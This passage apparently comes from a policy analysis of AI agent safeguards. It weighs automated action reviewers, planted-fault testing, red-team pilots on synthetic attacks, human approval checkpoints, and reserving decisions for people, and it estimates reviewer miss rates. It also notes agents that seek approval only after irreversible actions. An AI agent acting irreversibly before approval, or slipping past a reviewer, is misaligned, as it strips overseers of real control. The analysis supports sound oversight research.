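An agent developer can change the default for most of its users at once, as Anthropic did with auto mode. It should therefore concentrate on shaping for dangers that a reviewer can recognise, since shaping costs little per user and needs nobody else's consent. When its reviewer keeps missing a fault, the developer can have the product leave the decision to the user, for example by listing possible duplicate records instead of merging them. The product then does less of the unattended work customers pay for, so developers will probably do this mainly where mistakes cost those customers money.

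To tell these faults apart, the developer has to plant known errors and see how many get past the reviewer. Counting blocked actions is not enough. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May included a block, which shows that the reviewer is active but not how much it misses.

A regulator can require the same safeguard from every developer, but it has to choose what to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that several companies' systems share a basic design in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after a person's recorded decision. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how well people detect problems, intervene and recover, not just whether a product has an approval button. The paper argues that a person has no control if an agent asks for approval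 only after doing something irreversible, because the request merely notifies them.

Regulators can also reserve a decision for people, which raises θ to 100% in that use. No market rival can do this. With k at 0.2, it prevents 80% of the harm from agents, so it does better than any feature that prevents less than that. But it gives up everything agents do well in that use, so it makes most sense where the harm is severe and falls on outsiders, as when a hospital decides which patients to treat first.

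A philanthropic funder with a few million dollars can't change any product's default and is unlikely to move the whole market. In June 2026 Codex alone had more than 5 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), and 6.25% of them would be more than 300,000 people. A niche is easier to win but accounts for less of the harm. If it accounts for 10% of the harm from hidden faults, a rival needs 62.5% of that niche to match a feature that catches 5% of such faults everywhere.

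Independent testing may be a better use of a small budget. Apollo Research's pilot with Anthropic took two weeks, and auto mode's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Raising a catch rate from 88% to 93% prevents 42% of the remaining harm, and a rival would need 52% of use to match that. A rival would need only 6.25% of use to match the same five-point gain starting from zero, because there would be far more harm left for it to prevent.

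The pilot depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and a developer with a commercial reason to improve its reviewer may do so without a grant. The funder should count only the difference its money makes. Counting this way favours work that developers have little reason to pay for, such as checkpoints, incident registers and tools for a niche where people need to decide for themselves.

The funder could also pay for a trial to measure k. Suppose agents with good safeguards cause harm in 10% of test tasks and people with an augmentation tool in 2%. A trial with about 140 tasks in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If agents caused harm in only one task in 1,000, the trial would need about 15,000 tasks in each group. It should therefore use tasks with known traps, although the results would then be less applicable to ordinary work.

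A small software builder has little influence on the market but can matter a lot to each customer. If a firm uses the builder's tool for every possible duplicate record, θ for that task is 100%. The best opportunities are tasks where the right answer depends on things customers know but haven't written down. The builder could instead make safeguards for agents, such as better-timed requests for confirmation. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The experiment measured speed and preference, so a builder can't use these results to estimate how much harm the feature would prevent.

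Reaching customers may be getting easier. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) says outside developers can now launch products inside ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users. Shipper's *Vibe Check* (2026) describes a directory of these products and automatic recommendations during conversations. But OpenAI launched its own persistent agents inside ChatGPT on the same day, so a builder that relies on ChatGPT for customers would be competing with the company that controls the recommendations.

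### When to switch

Each actor should decide in advance what would change its mind. The thresholds here are matters of judgement.

| Actor | Starting strategy | Observation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent developer | Improve the reviewer | One kind of planted fault gets through about as often after two rounds of improvement | Leave those decisions to users |
| Regulator | Require agents to pass tests | Harm to outsiders per million agent actions doesn't fall within a year | Reserve the most harmful decisions for people |
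| Funder | Back a rival in one niche | A trial puts k above 0.5, or users return to agents when free access ends | Fund independent tests of agents |
| Small builder | Sell an augmentation tool | Users accept planted bad suggestions nearly as often as good ones | Redesign the tool, or build safeguards for agents |

The regulator should also be ready to switch back if people turn out to cause more harm than agents would in a use it has reserved for people.

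### What the rule leaves out

Some harms are not separate events. No single action causes a loss of skill, which shows up years later as a lower catch rate or a higher k. The specialists who followed their agent's coin-flip preferences made no identifiable mistake either, but if thousands of analysts used an agent with the same preference, their conclusions could shift together without anyone noticing. The rule also leaves out concentration of power. An automatic reviewer gets full credit for the commands it stops, even if one company ends up judging the actions of millions of people's agents.

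Comparing average losses can be misleading when a risk is catastrophic. Suppose ordinary mistakes cost $20 million a year and a $1 billion disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, for an expected total of $30 million. A reviewer that prevents 87% of the ordinary damage but would miss the disaster reduces the expected total by 58% and leaves the chance of disaster at 1%. A rival with 6.25% of use would reduce that chance only to about 0.94%, even if it were perfectly safe. For such risks it is better to compare the chance of disaster directly, and strict limits on what agents can access may reduce that chance more than either project.

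The catch rate also covers only the dangers that were tested. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are built to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every way they might fail. A feature may catch 89% of the dangers its testers thought of and a much smaller share of the rest.

Finally, the rule assesses each strategy on its own, although successful shaping leaves a rival less harm to prevent. With k at 0.2, an augmentation tool would cause as much harm as an agent that let through 17% of plainly dangerous commands, and the automatic reviewer lets through only 11%. Moving work from an agent with this reviewer to the tool would increase harm from these commands, unless the tool had a similar reviewer. With hidden faults, each strategy barely reduces the other's effect. The feature and a rival with 6.25% of use would each prevent 5% of the harm alone, and 9.7% together.
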